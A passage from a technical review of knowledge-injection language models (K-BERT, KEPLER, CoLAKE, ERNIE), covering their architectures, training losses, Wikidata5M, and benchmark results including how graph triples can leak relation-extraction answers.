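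In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran K-BERT five times on the medical task and got an average F1 of 94.00, with a spread of 0.18. This supports K-BERT's published score of 94.2. However, they copied BERT's score of 92.5 from the original paper instead of rerunning BERT, and random triples did about as well as matching ones.

None of the twelve tasks is relation extraction or requires multi-hop inference, so K-BERT's place in the literature on factual reasoning rests on its design and on other people's tests. Relation extraction would also pose a special problem for K-BERT, because it can insert the answer into its own input. For example, if a sentence marks Tim Cook and Apple as the entities to relate and the graph contains (Tim Cook, CEO, Apple), K-BERT adds that triple to the sentence.

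### Removing the soft positions and the visible matrix

Liu and colleagues tested whether both devices matter by fine-tuning two variants of K-BERT, one with hard positions and one without the visible matrix, so that all tokens could attend to each other. Both variants did worse than the full K-BERT on legal question answering with CN-DBpedia and on medical entity recognition with MedicalKG. On the legal task, the variant without the visible matrix scored below plain BERT, so adding triples without the matrix hurt performance. The full K-BERT reached its best score on that task after two passes over the training data, while BERT needed four.

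The drop below BERT shows that carelessly inserted triples can hurt. Liu and colleagues take it as proof of knowledge noise, but the cause may be the broken sentence rather than the facts. With soft positions but no matrix, "CEO" and "is" both appear to follow "Cook", and every token can attend to both. A model could fail on such input even if each fact were useful.

A simple control would separate the two explanations by leaving the sentence intact and adding the triples after it as ordinary sentences, such as "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple". Colon-Hernandez and colleagues note that this comparison is missing. Without it, one can't tell whether K-BERT's tree is better than plain text, or whether the visible matrix mostly repairs a problem the tree created.

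## How does KEPLER train one encoder on text and triples?

Unlike K-BERT, KEPLER uses the graph only during training. It computes an entity's embedding by running the encoder on the entity's Wikipedia description, rather than looking it up in a table. Training these embeddings to fit the triples therefore updates the language model's weights.

### Descriptions as entity embeddings

To score the triple (Tim Cook, CEO of, Apple), KEPLER passes the opening section of Tim Cook's Wikipedia page, up to 512 tokens, through an encoder initialized from RoBERTa-base. The encoder's output for the start token, a vector of 768 numbers, is h. The same encoder produces t from the opening section of Apple's page. Only the relation vector r comes from a table, which has one learned row for each of the 822 relations. The score is the TransE distance d(h + r, t), with the L1 norm.

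In TransE, a training step updates the stored vectors of only the entities involved. KEPLER has no stored entity vectors, so the step adjusts the encoder's weights instead. This slightly changes the encoder's output for every other text, so a triple about Apple can affect how it encodes an unrelated sentence. After training, the encoder needs no entity linker or extra layers, and it can produce a vector for an entity newly added to the graph, as long as the entity has a description.

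It is less clear what the encoder learns from a triple. A description of Tim Cook is likely to mention Apple, so the encoder can reduce the loss by finding the fact in the text instead of memorising it. In *Fast-and-Frugal Text-Graph Transformers are Effective Link Predictors*, Coman, Moens and colleagues (2024) describe a range of difficulty. If the description mentions the relation, predicting the triple resembles relation extraction, and if it doesn't, the model has to infer a missing fact. Wang and colleagues count the first case as a strength because it teaches KEPLER to extract facts from text, but that is a different ability from storing them. What KEPLER learns from descriptions also has to carry over to the ordinary sentences in language tasks.

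### The two losses

KEPLER makes false triples in the same way as TransE, n of them for each true one. The knowledge loss is

L_KE = −log σ(γ − d(h + r, t)) − (1/n) Σ log σ(d(hᵢ′ + r, tᵢ′) − γ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the false triples. KEPLER uses n = 1.

The first term is small if the true triple's distance is well below the margin γ, and the second is small if the false triple's distance is well above it. In the original TransE loss, only the difference between the two distances matters.

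In the earlier toy example, the true triple had distance 0 and the false one distance 3. With γ = 4, the first term is −log σ(4) ≈ 0.02. The second is −log σ(3 − 4) = −log σ(−1) ≈ 1.31, because the false triple's distance is less than γ. The total is about 1.33, nearly all of it from the false triple, so the next training step mainly increases that triple's distance. Once the distance reaches 8, the second term is also about 0.02 and the total is about 0.04.

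KEPLER adds this loss to the usual one for masked language modelling, with equal weight:

L = L_KE + L_MLM

The second loss uses English Wikipedia and the book collection from BERT's training. It is meant to preserve the encoder's ability to process ordinary text while it learns from descriptions. Both losses train the same encoder, but each step samples passages for masking separately from the descriptions.

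Wang and colleagues trained KEPLER with γ = 4 and 10 passes over the data for language tasks, and with γ = 9 and 30 passes for link prediction. Its link prediction scores therefore come from a different trained model than its relation extraction scores.

### The variants

Wang and colleagues changed one part of KEPLER at a time:

| Variant | Change | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| KEPLER-Rel | The encoder also reads a description of the relation, which replaces the relation table | Whether text gives better relation vectors |
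| KEPLER-Cond | The encoder reads the entity's description together with the relation's | Whether an entity needs a different vector for each relation |
| KEPLER-WordNet | WordNet replaces Wikidata5M | The choice of graph |
| KEPLER-W+W | Both graphs, each with its own knowledge loss | Whether the graphs complement each other |
| KEPLER-OnlyDesc | Masked language modelling on the entity descriptions alone | The effect of the general text |
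| KEPLER-KE | Knowledge loss alone | The effect of masked language modelling |

The continued-training baseline is the counterpart of KEPLER-KE, with the text loss but no knowledge loss.

The conditioned variant, KEPLER-Cond, gives an entity different vectors for different relations, so Tim Cook has one vector for what he runs and another for where he was born. This partly answers the CoLAKE paper's objection to ERNIE that a single vector can't serve every relation. The objection also applies to the main version of KEPLER.

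### Wikidata5M

KEPLER needs a graph whose entities all have good descriptions, and existing datasets were too small or lacked such descriptions. FB15k-237, a common benchmark taken from Freebase, has only 14,541 entities. To build Wikidata5M, Wang and colleagues matched each Wikidata entity to its English Wikipedia page and used the page's first section as the description. They dropped entities without a page or with a description under five words, then kept the triples whose head and tail entities both remained and whose relation had a non-empty page in Wikidata. The finished graph has 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million triples. A third of the entities are people, and 8% are biological groups such as species. Another 2.6% are Wikipedia list pages, which are hardly entities in the usual sense.

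The dataset has two splits. The transductive split sets aside 5,163 triples for validation and 5,133 for testing. The test set is small because the model must score every entity as a possible head and as a possible tail of each test triple, which takes about 47 billion scores even at this size.

For the inductive split, Wang and colleagues sampled connected pieces of the graph and held them out whole. The test part has 7,475 entities and 6,894 triples. About 114,000 triples are in none of the training, validation and test parts, presumably because they link entities from different parts. Cutting these links leaves the test part with less than one triple per entity, compared with 4.5 in training.

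Although the test entities are new to the graph, the encoder may already have been trained on text about them. Their descriptions come from English Wikipedia, which is also part of the text for masked language modelling.

### Link prediction results

The scores below are MRR multiplied by 100. DKRL, a 2016 method, also computes entity vectors from descriptions, but it uses a small convolutional network without pretraining.

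| Model | Inductive | Transductive |
|---|---|---|
| TransE, 64 false triples per true one | – | 25.3 |
| TransE, one false triple | – | 6.0 |
| DKRL | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| RoBERTa | 7.4 | 0.1 |
| Continued-training baseline | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| KEPLER-KE | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| KEPLER-Rel | 33.4 | 6.6 |
| KEPLER (main version) | 35.1 | 15.4 |
| KEPLER-Cond | 40.2 | 21.0 |

KEPLER clearly beats DKRL on new entities. Its lead over the RoBERTa baseline with continued training is much larger but less informative. RoBERTa isn't trained to place h + r near t, so a low score doesn't show that it lacks the facts.

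Training with the knowledge loss alone gives only about half of KEPLER's score in both settings, so training on text helps with the triples too. Adding relation descriptions lowers the score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the descriptions' poor quality: they average under 12 words and resemble each other. Conditioning on the relation improves the score in both settings. Later papers usually take their "KEPLER" score from this variant, although the main version did best on most language tasks.

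The scores in the two columns are not comparable, because the transductive test has about 600 times as many candidates as the inductive test. A random ranking would score about 0.13 in the inductive test and 0.0003 in the transductive test. KEPLER ranked the correct entity 32nd on average in the inductive test, within the top 0.43% of candidates, and 14,454th in the transductive test, within the top 0.31%. Relative to the number of candidates, KEPLER did slightly better in the transductive test, although its MRR there is less than half as high.

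### Why did TransE do better on known entities?

KEPLER scored 15.4 in the transductive test, below TransE's 25.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the computation that false triples require. TransE looks up a stored vector for each false entity, whereas KEPLER must run a 12-layer network over the entity's description. The team therefore trained KEPLER with only one false triple per true one and 30 passes over the data, compared with 64 false triples and 1,000 passes for TransE. With one false triple per true one, TransE's score fell to 6.0, well below KEPLER's.

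This control shows that TransE needs many false triples, but not that KEPLER would outperform TransE if KEPLER had them too. TransE also has far more capacity to memorise, with 2.4 billion parameters on Wikidata5M against KEPLER's 125 million. Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla (2022) shrank ComplEx, a graph-only method, to KEPLER's size in *Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering*. It still scored 23.9, compared with 21.0 for KEPLER-Cond.

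KEPLER does much better on average rank, however, at 14,454 against TransE's 109,370. TransE more often puts the right entity at the very top, but when it doesn't, it can rank that entity very far down the list. A description probably tells KEPLER at least what kind of thing the answer should be.

*SimKGC* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses more false triples with little extra computation. Its model has two BERT encoders, one for the head's description together with the relation and one for the tail's description. It trains on 1,024 triples at once, and each triple uses the tails of the others, whose vectors are already computed, as false answers. With vectors saved from the two previous batches and the head itself as one more false answer, each true triple has 3,072 false ones. SimKGC scored 35.8 in the transductive test and 71.4 in the inductive one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report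 that it was the first text-based model to beat the graph-only methods.

However, the number of false triples was only part of the reason. SimKGC also has a different loss, InfoNCE, which gives more weight to false answers that the model finds plausible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues separated the two factors on WN18RR, a dataset of about 41,000 WordNet entries:

| Loss | False answers | MRR |
|---|---|---|
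| InfoNCE | 255 | 64.4 |
| InfoNCE | 5 | 48.8 |
| Margin loss | 255 | 39.5 |
| Margin loss | 5 | 38.0 |
| Margin loss, more weight on plausible false answers | 255 | 57.8 |

Using fifty times as many false answers with an ordinary margin loss added only 1.5 points. KEPLER's loss differs from both of these, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it suggests that 64 false triples might not have been enough for KEPLER to catch up.

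SimKGC also reports that text-based models tend to give the head entity as the answer, because its description overlaps most with the question. Training with the head as a false answer raised the inductive MRR from 60.3 to 71.3. KEPLER may have had the same problem. In the inductive test, it ranked the right entity first only 15.4% of the time but in the top three 46.9% of the time, as one would expect if a single wrong candidate often took first place.

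### Later models on Wikidata5M

Saxena and colleagues trained their model, KGT5, without false triples. It receives a question such as "predict tail: barack obama | born in" and generates the answer's name. At each step, training compares the right token with all other tokens in the vocabulary. KGT5 scored 30.0 in the transductive test with only 60 million parameters. Saxena and colleagues found it good at inferring unseen facts but rather poor at memorising those in its training data. Combining it with ComplEx, which memorises better, raised the score to 33.6.

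In *Friendly Neighbors*, Kochsiek, Saxena and colleagues (2023) built KGT5-context by adding up to 100 of the entity's neighbours in the graph to KGT5's input. The original KGT5 predicted the genre of *Yambaó* as Latin pop from the name alone, but the neighbours show that it is a Mexican film. KGT5-context scored 37.8, or 42.6 with descriptions. Like K-BERT, it needs the graph whenever it runs. In about 7% of the validation triples, the answer is already among the neighbours, linked by a different relation.

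Kochsiek and colleagues also ran SimKGC with entity names but no descriptions, and its score fell from 35.8 to 21.2. Much of such a model's apparent knowledge about an entity evidently comes from the description in its input. The team trained their own model from scratch because a pretrained model's training text might have included the test facts, a risk that applies to both KEPLER and SimKGC.

| Model | Year | Transductive | Inductive |
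|---|---|---|---|
| KEPLER-Cond | 2019 | 21.0 | 40.2 |
| SimKGC | 2022 | 35.8 | 71.4 |
| KGT5 | 2022 | 30.0 | – |
| KGT5-context, with descriptions | 2023 | 42.6 | – |
| FnF-T (text only) | 2024 | – | 59.7 |
| FnF-TG (text and neighbours) | 2024 | – | 79.9 |
| Bridge | 2024 | 46.2 | – |
| KGC-ERC, with descriptions | 2025 | 43.3 | – |

*Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with Entity Neighborhood and Relation Context* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents KGC-ERC, which extends KGT5-context by adding other triples with the same relation to the input. *Bridge Structural Knowledge and Pre-trained Language Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Bridge, which has the best transductive score in the table. Bridge resembles KEPLER in that it computes h, r and t with BERT and scores them with a formula from the graph-only methods. With TransE's h +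 r, it reached 45.4, three times the score of KEPLER's main version, so the formula was not the cause of KEPLER's lower score.

The inductive results also support this. Coman and colleagues' two models, FnF-T and FnF-TG, keep the TransE distance and a margin loss. Even with the smallest BERT they tried, the text-only FnF-T scored 52.6, well above KEPLER-Cond with its full-size encoder. FnF-TG, which adds neighbours, had the best inductive score in the table, 79.9, although the test entities have few neighbours. On two smaller datasets, Coman and colleagues traced their gains over an earlier text-based model mostly to larger batches, longer vectors and more false triples.

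Relations that never occurred in training remain difficult. Coman and colleagues removed the rarest relations from the training data and tested the smallest version of FnF-TG on them. It scored 40.1, compared with 72.6 when the training data included these relations. Coman and colleagues also write that KEPLER can't handle new relations at all. This is true of the main version, but KEPLER-Rel computes relation vectors from text, so it could at least make predictions for new relations.

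All these scores probably understate how often the models are right, because Wikidata lacks many true facts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had people check 100 of SimKGC's first answers that were marked wrong in the transductive test, and 49% were correct. For example, the expected answer for a person born in St. Louis was Timothy P. Green, but SimKGC's answer was a boxer who was also born there. Counting such answers would roughly double SimKGC's share of correct first answers, from 31%.

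Unlike KEPLER, the later models in the table don't train with masked language modelling, and their purpose is to complete graphs, not to improve a general language model. Their progress shows that encoders can learn a great deal from triples and descriptions, but it doesn't show that this training makes a model better at reading ordinary text. The training does carry over to other graphs. In *Pre-training Transformers for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023), first training on Wikidata5M raised the inductive MRR from 30.9 to 39.5 on WordNet data and from 23.0 to 27.5 on Freebase data.

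Recent work has moved to much larger language models, with mixed results. *GS-Quant* (2026) reports an MRR of 62.9 on WN18RR with a 14-billion-parameter model, below the 66.6 that SimKGC reached with two BERT encoders. On FB15k-237, where entities have many more links, the same model scored 45.1, above SimKGC's 33.6.

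## How does CoLAKE join a sentence and its facts in one graph?

CoLAKE writes triples into the input as K-BERT does, but it starts during pretraining and gives each entity its own embedding. Sun and colleagues call this input a word-knowledge graph. Its nodes are words, entities and relations, and a single encoder processes all of them.

### Building the word-knowledge graph

Take the sentence "Harry Potter points his wand at Lord Voldemort". CoLAKE turns it into a graph in four steps:

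1. Every word becomes a node and connects to every other word. This is how ordinary self-attention already treats a sentence.
2. A single entity node replaces the words of each linked name. "Harry Potter" and "Lord Voldemort" are now one node each, and both stay connected to all the remaining words. These are the anchor nodes.
3. Each anchor receives up to 15 neighbouring relations and their entities, drawn at random from Wikidata5M. The triple (Harry Potter, mother, Lily Potter) adds a node for "mother", connected to the anchor, and a node for Lily Potter, connected to "mother".
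4. An entity can occur only once in the graph. The triple (Harry Potter, enemy of, Lord Voldemort) therefore adds just one node, "enemy of", which connects the two anchors.

During pretraining, CoLAKE takes the names and their entities from the links in Wikipedia articles, so this stage needs no automatic entity linker. Later mentions of an entity usually have no link and remain ordinary words.

In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues justify the entity nodes by noting that BERT splits rare names into pieces and then relies on their spelling. Their example, taken from earlier work, is the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi, whose name BERT associates with Italian without having learned who he is. Training can adjust an entity node's vector independently of the spelling. Thename still determines the initial vector, though, which according to Sun and colleagues' code page is the average of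 RoBERTa's vectors for the pieces of the entity's known names. Zhen and colleagues write that CoLAKE starts from entity descriptions, as KEPLER does, but this seems to be a mistake.

In this sentence, the triple about Harry Potter's enemy matters more than the one about his mother. Harry Potter's anchor starts from the same vector in every sentence, much as in ERNIE, but it then attends to the words and to the separate triples. Words such as "wand" and "points" can therefore change how much weight "enemy of" receives in the next layer.

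Only attention can select the triples relevant to the sentence, because CoLAKE samples an entity's neighbours at random. The sampling hardly matters for most entities, since an entity in Wikidata5M is the head of 4.5 triples on average and the limit is 15. But a famous person or a country can have far more, and the sample may then leave out the relevant triple.

### Attention between direct neighbours

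CoLAKE takes its attention mask from K-BERT's visible matrix, but applies it more strictly. In each layer, a node attends only to itself and to the nodes it connects to directly. For part of the example, the permitted pairs are:

| | Harry Potter | wand | Lord Voldemort | enemy of | mother | Lily Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| wand | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
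| Lord Voldemort | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| enemy of | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| mother | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lily Potter | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

In K-BERT, the words "Lily Potter" could attend to "Harry Potter" directly, but in CoLAKE the information has to pass through the relation between them. Information from "Lily Potter" reaches the relation "mother" in the first layer, Harry Potter in the second and "wand" in the third. Two facts attached to different anchors are at most five steps apart, so the encoder's 12 layers are enough to connect them. Sun and colleagues describe CoLAKE as a pretrained graph neural network, a network in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors.

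CoLAKE also uses K-BERT's soft positions. Harry Potter has position 1, "mother" has position 2 and Lily Potter has position 3. The word "points" also has position 2, as it would without the triple. CoLAKE adds a type embedding, a vector that marks each node as a word, an entity or a relation. K-BERT did not need one because its input contained only words.

| | K-BERT | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Form of an injected entity | The words of its name | One node with a learned embedding |
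| Name in the sentence | Stays as words | An anchor node replaces it |
| Attention within a triple | Between all its words | Between direct neighbours only |
| Triples first enter during | Fine-tuning | Pretraining |

### What the model learns from each masked node

CoLAKE's training objective is masked language modelling extended to the whole graph. The procedure selects 15% of the nodes, whatever their type, and treats them as BERT treats its selected words, except that a random replacement is always a node of the same type. What the model can learn depends on the node:

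- For a hidden word, such as "wand", the task is the same as in BERT, except that the entities and triples can help with the guess.
- For a hidden anchor, the model has to work out from "points his wand at Lord Voldemort" that the missing entity is Harry Potter. This ties the entity embeddings to the word vectors, which ERNIE's separately trained embeddings lacked.
- For a hidden entity outside the sentence, such as Lily Potter, the task resembles link prediction: given Harry Potter and "mother", name the tail.
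- For a hidden relation between two anchors, the model has both entities and a sentence that mentions them, so the task is close to relation extraction.
- For any other hidden relation, the model has to infer it mainly from the two entities on either side.

Relation extraction during pretraining relies on the assumption, not always true, that if the graph links two entities, a sentence that names both has something to do with that link. The example sentence at least suggests that the two are enemies, but "Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort both have wands made by Ollivander" doesn't, and the expected answer would still be "enemy of". The model can reduce its loss on such sentences by memorising how the pair is related. Like K-Adapter, CoLAKE is also pretrained on a version of a task that its designers later use to test it.

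Hidden anchors raise another problem. If the hidden node's neighbours include "mother" with Lily Potter and "enemy of" with Lord Voldemort, the model can identify Harry Potter without using the sentence, and would then learn nothing about how the entity relates to language. Sun and colleagues therefore discard the anchors' neighbours half of the time, which leaves the sentence as the only source of clues. This probably also gets the model used to inputs without triples. For the LAMA test of factual recall, for example, Sun and colleagues tell users on their code page to download only the encoder, without the entity embeddings.

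### Training with three million entity embeddings

Sun and colleagues trained CoLAKE on 26 million samples built from English Wikipedia and Wikidata5M. The model has embeddings for about 3.1 million entities, roughly two thirds of those in Wikidata5M. The rest were presumably left out because they were too rare in the training samples. The code counts how often each entity occurs before it sets the list of entities to embed.

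The entity embeddings take up far more space than the encoder. At RoBERTa's 768 numbers per vector, 3.1 million entities need about 2.4 billion numbers, or 9.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The encoder has about 125 million parameters. Training needs several times as much memory because common training methods store additional values for every parameter. Liu and colleagues had cited the size of such tables as a reason to avoid entity embeddings.

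CoLAKE keeps the table in main memory and the rest of the model on the GPUs. For each batch, a GPU fetches only the embeddings of the entities that occur in it, computes their updates and sends the updates back. Several GPUs do this at the same time without waiting for each other, so one may occasionally use a slightly outdated embedding. With millions of entities, two batches seldom change the same rare one at once.

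Predicting a hidden entity would also be slow if the model had to score all 3.1 million candidates, so CoLAKE compares the right entity with a sample of wrong ones. The chance of drawing an entity is proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4. If one entity occurs 10,000 times in the data and another 16 times, sampling by plain frequency would draw the first 625 times as often. With the 3/4 power, the ratio is 125, since 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000 and 16^(3/4) = 8. Common entities are still drawn more often, but rare ones appear among the wrong answers more than they would under plain frequency sampling. Predicting a hidden relation doesn't require sampling because there are only 822 relations.

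Sun and colleagues criticize ERNIE for needing retraining after every change to the graph. CoLAKE's design only partly solves this problem. It can take a new triple between known entities as input without retraining, but a new entity has no trained embedding, so CoLAKE has to infer what it can from the neighbouring nodes.

### The graph-completion test

To test how well CoLAKE combines text and triples, Sun and colleagues designed a task that they call word-knowledge graph completion. The model receives two entities and a sentence that states how they are related, and it ranks the possible relations. In the transductive version the entities are known from training, and in the inductive version they are not. The scores are MRR multiplied by 100:

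| Setting | Baseline | Baseline's score | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive | RotatE | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| Inductive | DKRL | 8.2 | 28.1 |

RotatE is a graph-only method like TransE, but it represents a relation as a rotation instead of a shift. DKRL is the description-based method from the KEPLER comparison. These scores can't be compared with KEPLER's link prediction scores, because choosing a relation is much easier than picking an entity from thousands or millions.

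The comparison favours CoLAKE because it has the sentence that states the fact, whereas RotatE has only its vectors for the two entities, and DKRL has descriptions that may not mention the fact. For CoLAKE, the test is relation extraction with entity embeddings, a task it has practised in pretraining by predicting hidden relations between anchors. A fairer baseline would be RoBERTa, fine-tuned to predict the relation from the same sentences. Running CoLAKE without the sentence would also show how well it has learned the triples themselves. As it stands, the result shows that a model with a sentence and a graph beats a model with a graph, as one would expect.

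CoLAKE's score falls from 82.5 to 28.1 when the entities are unfamiliar, even though the sentence states the relation in both settings. A score of 82.5 means that the right relation usually comes first or second, while 28.1 is about what a model would get if it always ranked the right relation between third and fourth. CoLAKE therefore seems to depend heavily on embeddings that it has already trained. This may be a side effect of replacing names with anchors, which removes any clues that a name gives about an unfamiliar entity. Sun and colleagues present the inductive result as a strength, and it is well above DKRL's, but it also suggests that CoLAKE would struggle with text about people and companies that are new to its graph.

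### Does the graph harm general language ability?

On GLUE, Sun and colleagues report an average of 86.4 for RoBERTa, 86.3 for CoLAKE and 84.9 for KEPLER. CoLAKE scored almost as high as RoBERTa, which is some evidence against the worry of Liu and colleagues that pretraining with a graph would blur the meanings of related names. However, GLUE requires little knowledge of names and might not reveal such damage.

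The figures make KEPLER look worse than it probably is. More than half of its shortfall comes from one task, RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. KEPLER scored 70.8 on it, compared with 78.7 for RoBERTa and 77.9 for CoLAKE. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and Wang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning directly on such small datasets gives unstable results. When they fine-tuned first on MNLI, a much larger dataset for the same kind of judgement, and took the median of five runs, KEPLER scored 85.2 on RTE, above RoBERTa's 80.9.

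The GLUE scores in the KEPLER paper average 86.8 for KEPLER, 86.7 for RoBERTa and 86.4 for the continued-training baseline, so KEPLER lost nothing by that measure either. The average did fall, to 84.7, when Wang and colleagues restricted the text for masked language modelling to entity descriptions. The score on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, fell the most, from 63.6 to 55.8.

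## How much do these models gain in relation extraction, and can leaked answers explain it?

KEPLER beats its continued-training baseline by 1.8 points on TACRED. KEPLER and CoLAKE gain up to four or five points on FewRel, but FewRel's answers come from Wikidata, the graph both models train on. The scores date from 2019 to 2023 and are for BERT-scale models.

### Scores on TACRED

For TACRED, Wang and colleagues put special tokens around the two entity names in each sentence. A classifier then chose the relation from the encoder's vectors at the start of each name. The table includes the versions of ERNIE and KnowBert that they rebuilt on RoBERTa, the model KEPLER also starts from.

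| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.0 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| ERNIE, on BERT | 68.0 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| KnowBert, on BERT | 68.5 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa | 70.7 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| ERNIE, on RoBERTa | 70.7 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| KnowBert, on RoBERTa | 70.9 | 71.9 | 69.9 |
| Continued-training baseline | 70.2 | 70.8 | 69.6 |
| KEPLER | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| KEPLER-KE (knowledge loss alone) | 62.0 | 63.5 | 60.5 |

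ERNIE and KnowBert add 2.0 and 2.5 points when applied to BERT, but 0.0 and 0.2 when applied to RoBERTa. RoBERTa itself scores 4.7 points above BERT without any graph. Better training on text therefore helped more than either injection method and left both with almost nothing to add.

KEPLER scores 1.8 points higher than the continued-training baseline and 1.3 higher than plain RoBERTa. The two leads differ because the extra training on text slightly lowered RoBERTa's score. Training KEPLER with the knowledge loss alone lowers its score to 62.0, so the gain appears only when the model trains on ordinary text at the same time.

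The WordNet variant of KEPLER scored 71.3, 1.1 points above the baseline. WordNet has few facts about the people and companies in TACRED, so part of KEPLER's gain may have little to do with such facts.

Wang and colleagues also used TACRED to design KEPLER. They tried several values for the margin γ and the number of passes over the data, and kept those with the best TACRED F1. They then made the Wikidata version their main model because it scored highest on TACRED among the variants. They don't say whether they chose the settings using the development set or the test set.

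The best of several scores is usually a little higher because of luck. *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models with five random seeds each and found a standard deviation on TACRED of 0.49 for K-Adapter and 0.85 for ERNIE. If KEPLER's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and five settings are equally good, the best of the five would beat their average by about 0.6 through chance alone. That is a third of KEPLER's lead over the baseline, which has no margin hyperparameter to tune.

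### Two different tests called FewRel

KEPLER's FewRel scores come from the few-shot test. One way to classify from only a few examples is the prototype method. It averages the vectors of the example sentences for each relation, then assigns a new sentence to the relation with the closest average. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | 5 relations, 1 example each | 5 relations, 5 examples each | 10 relations, 1 example each | 10 relations, 5 examples each |
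|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7 | 89.6 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| ERNIE, on BERT | 89.4 | 94.7 | 84.2 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 95.8 | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| ERNIE, on RoBERTa | 87.8 | 95.6 | 80.1 | 91.5 |
| Continued-training baseline | 84.4 | 95.3 | 76.4 | 91.7 |
| KEPLER | 88.3 | 95.9 | 81.1 | 92.7 |

With five relations and one example of each, KEPLER leads its baseline by 3.9 points and makes a quarter fewer errors. With five examples of each, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. KEPLER leads plain RoBERTa by 2.5 points with one example and 0.2 with five. Wang and colleagues also tried a second method, which compares the new sentence with an example by putting both into one input. Under this method, KEPLER leads the baseline by 1.0 point with one example and 0.6 with five.

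Knowledge about entities probably helps most when there is only one example. One sentence doesn't show which of its features define the relation, and knowing what kinds of things the two names refer to rules out some possibilities. Five sentences provide much of the same information. ERNIE's lead over BERT also falls, from 8.7 points with one example to 5.1 with five.

However, the choice of classifier can matter more than injection. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports 91.1% in the 5-way 1-shot test with BERT's base version and no graph, about ten points above BERT's score in the table and nearly three above KEPLER's. It modified the prototype method by representing a sentence with the vectors at its two entity names instead of the start token's vector, and by comparing sentences by dot product instead of distance. Other details of the two experiments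 may differ, but KEPLER's one-shot gain comes from a comparison in which all the models did worse than they could have.

Sun and colleagues tested CoLAKE on the rearranged version of FewRel, which has ordinary supervised training and the same relations in training and testing. They report an F1 of 90.5 for CoLAKE, 88.3 for ERNIE, 85.3 for RoBERTa and 84.9 for BERT. CoLAKE's lead of 5.2 points over RoBERTa is the largest relation extraction gain for either model. But they give no continued-training baseline, so the lead includes any gain from training on more text.

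Sun and colleagues also change CoLAKE's input slightly for relation extraction. They keep each name and put its entity node next to it, whereas in pretraining the node replaces the name. The model can then use both the spelling of "Jean Marais" and the learned embedding of the actor.

On the entity typing test Open Entity, CoLAKE scored 76.4 and KEPLER 76.2, compared with 75.4 for RoBERTa and 74.3 for the continued-training baseline. The test has only 2,000 examples, and Cao and colleagues found that ERNIE's score on it had a standard deviation of 0.4 between random seeds, so the leads of 1.0 and 0.8 over RoBERTa are modest.

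### How FewRel leaks answers to ERNIE

Suppose a FewRel sentence mentions Harry Potter and Lily Potter, and the correct label is "mother". The label comes from Wikidata, so Wikidata contains the triple (Harry Potter, mother, Lily Potter). ERNIE's entity embeddings come from TransE, which represents the first entity, the relation and the second entity as vectors h, r and t. It places h + r close to t for the triples in Wikidata, so t − h is close to r. With the toy vectors h = (1, 0) and t = (1, 2), t − h = (0, 2), the vector for "mother". A classifier that learns to compare the two entity embeddings can therefore predict the relation without using the sentence.

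Cao and colleagues tested how much the entity embeddings that ERNIE uses reveal about the answer. For each pair of entities in FewRel, they applied a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the pairs in the training data with the most similar embeddings and copies their label. The classifier has no trained parameters and does not use the sentence, yet it reached an F1 of 69.7, while a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

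They then repeated the test after replacing entities with others of the same type, such as Tim Cook with Bill Gates, and after replacing them with entities of another type, such as Tim Cook with Microsoft. They also trained and tested ERNIE itself in each condition:

| Entity embeddings | Nearest neighbours, without the sentence | ERNIE, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.7 | 88.4 |
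| Wrong entity, same type | 42.1 | 86.9 |
| Wrong entity, different type | 17.7 | 85.2 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that ERNIE's performance may rely heavily on the leaked relations. The nearest-neighbour scores show that the answers are available to ERNIE, but not that ERNIE depends on them. ERNIE lost only 1.5 points when given wrong entities of the right type, so it must get most of its answers from the sentence.

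The leak matters more for ERNIE's gain over BERT, which is about 3.5 points. Nearly half of that gain disappears when wrong entities of the same type replace the correct ones, and almost all of it disappears when the replacements are of another type. Leaked facts could therefore explain up to about half of the gain, and knowledge of types could explain most of the rest. This is a rough estimate because BERT's score comes from a different set of experiments. The estimate may also overstate the leak's effect. Replacing a footballer with a politician keeps the type "person" but loses the occupation, which is useful even if it isn't the answer itself.

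A high score from the names alone doesn't prove that triples leaked, either. When Peng and colleagues gave plain BERT only the two names in the 5-way 1-shot test, it chose the right relation 70.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. BERT has no entity embeddings, so it must have relied on what it had already learned about the names or on their form.

### What remains after removing the test triples

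To prevent this leakage, Wang and colleagues removed all triples in the FewRel test set from Wikidata5M before training KEPLER, and Sun and colleagues did the same for CoLAKE. Neither model could learn the test triples directly from the graph, the way ERNIE's embeddings probably did.

Other information in the graph still reveals many of the answers. Sun and colleagues built their graph-completion test from FewRel's test set, after removing its triples from the graph. In the version with known entities, TransE ranked the right relation first in 60.3% of cases and RotatE in 64.7%, although neither method uses text. CoLAKE, which also used the sentence containing the entities, reached 72.1%.

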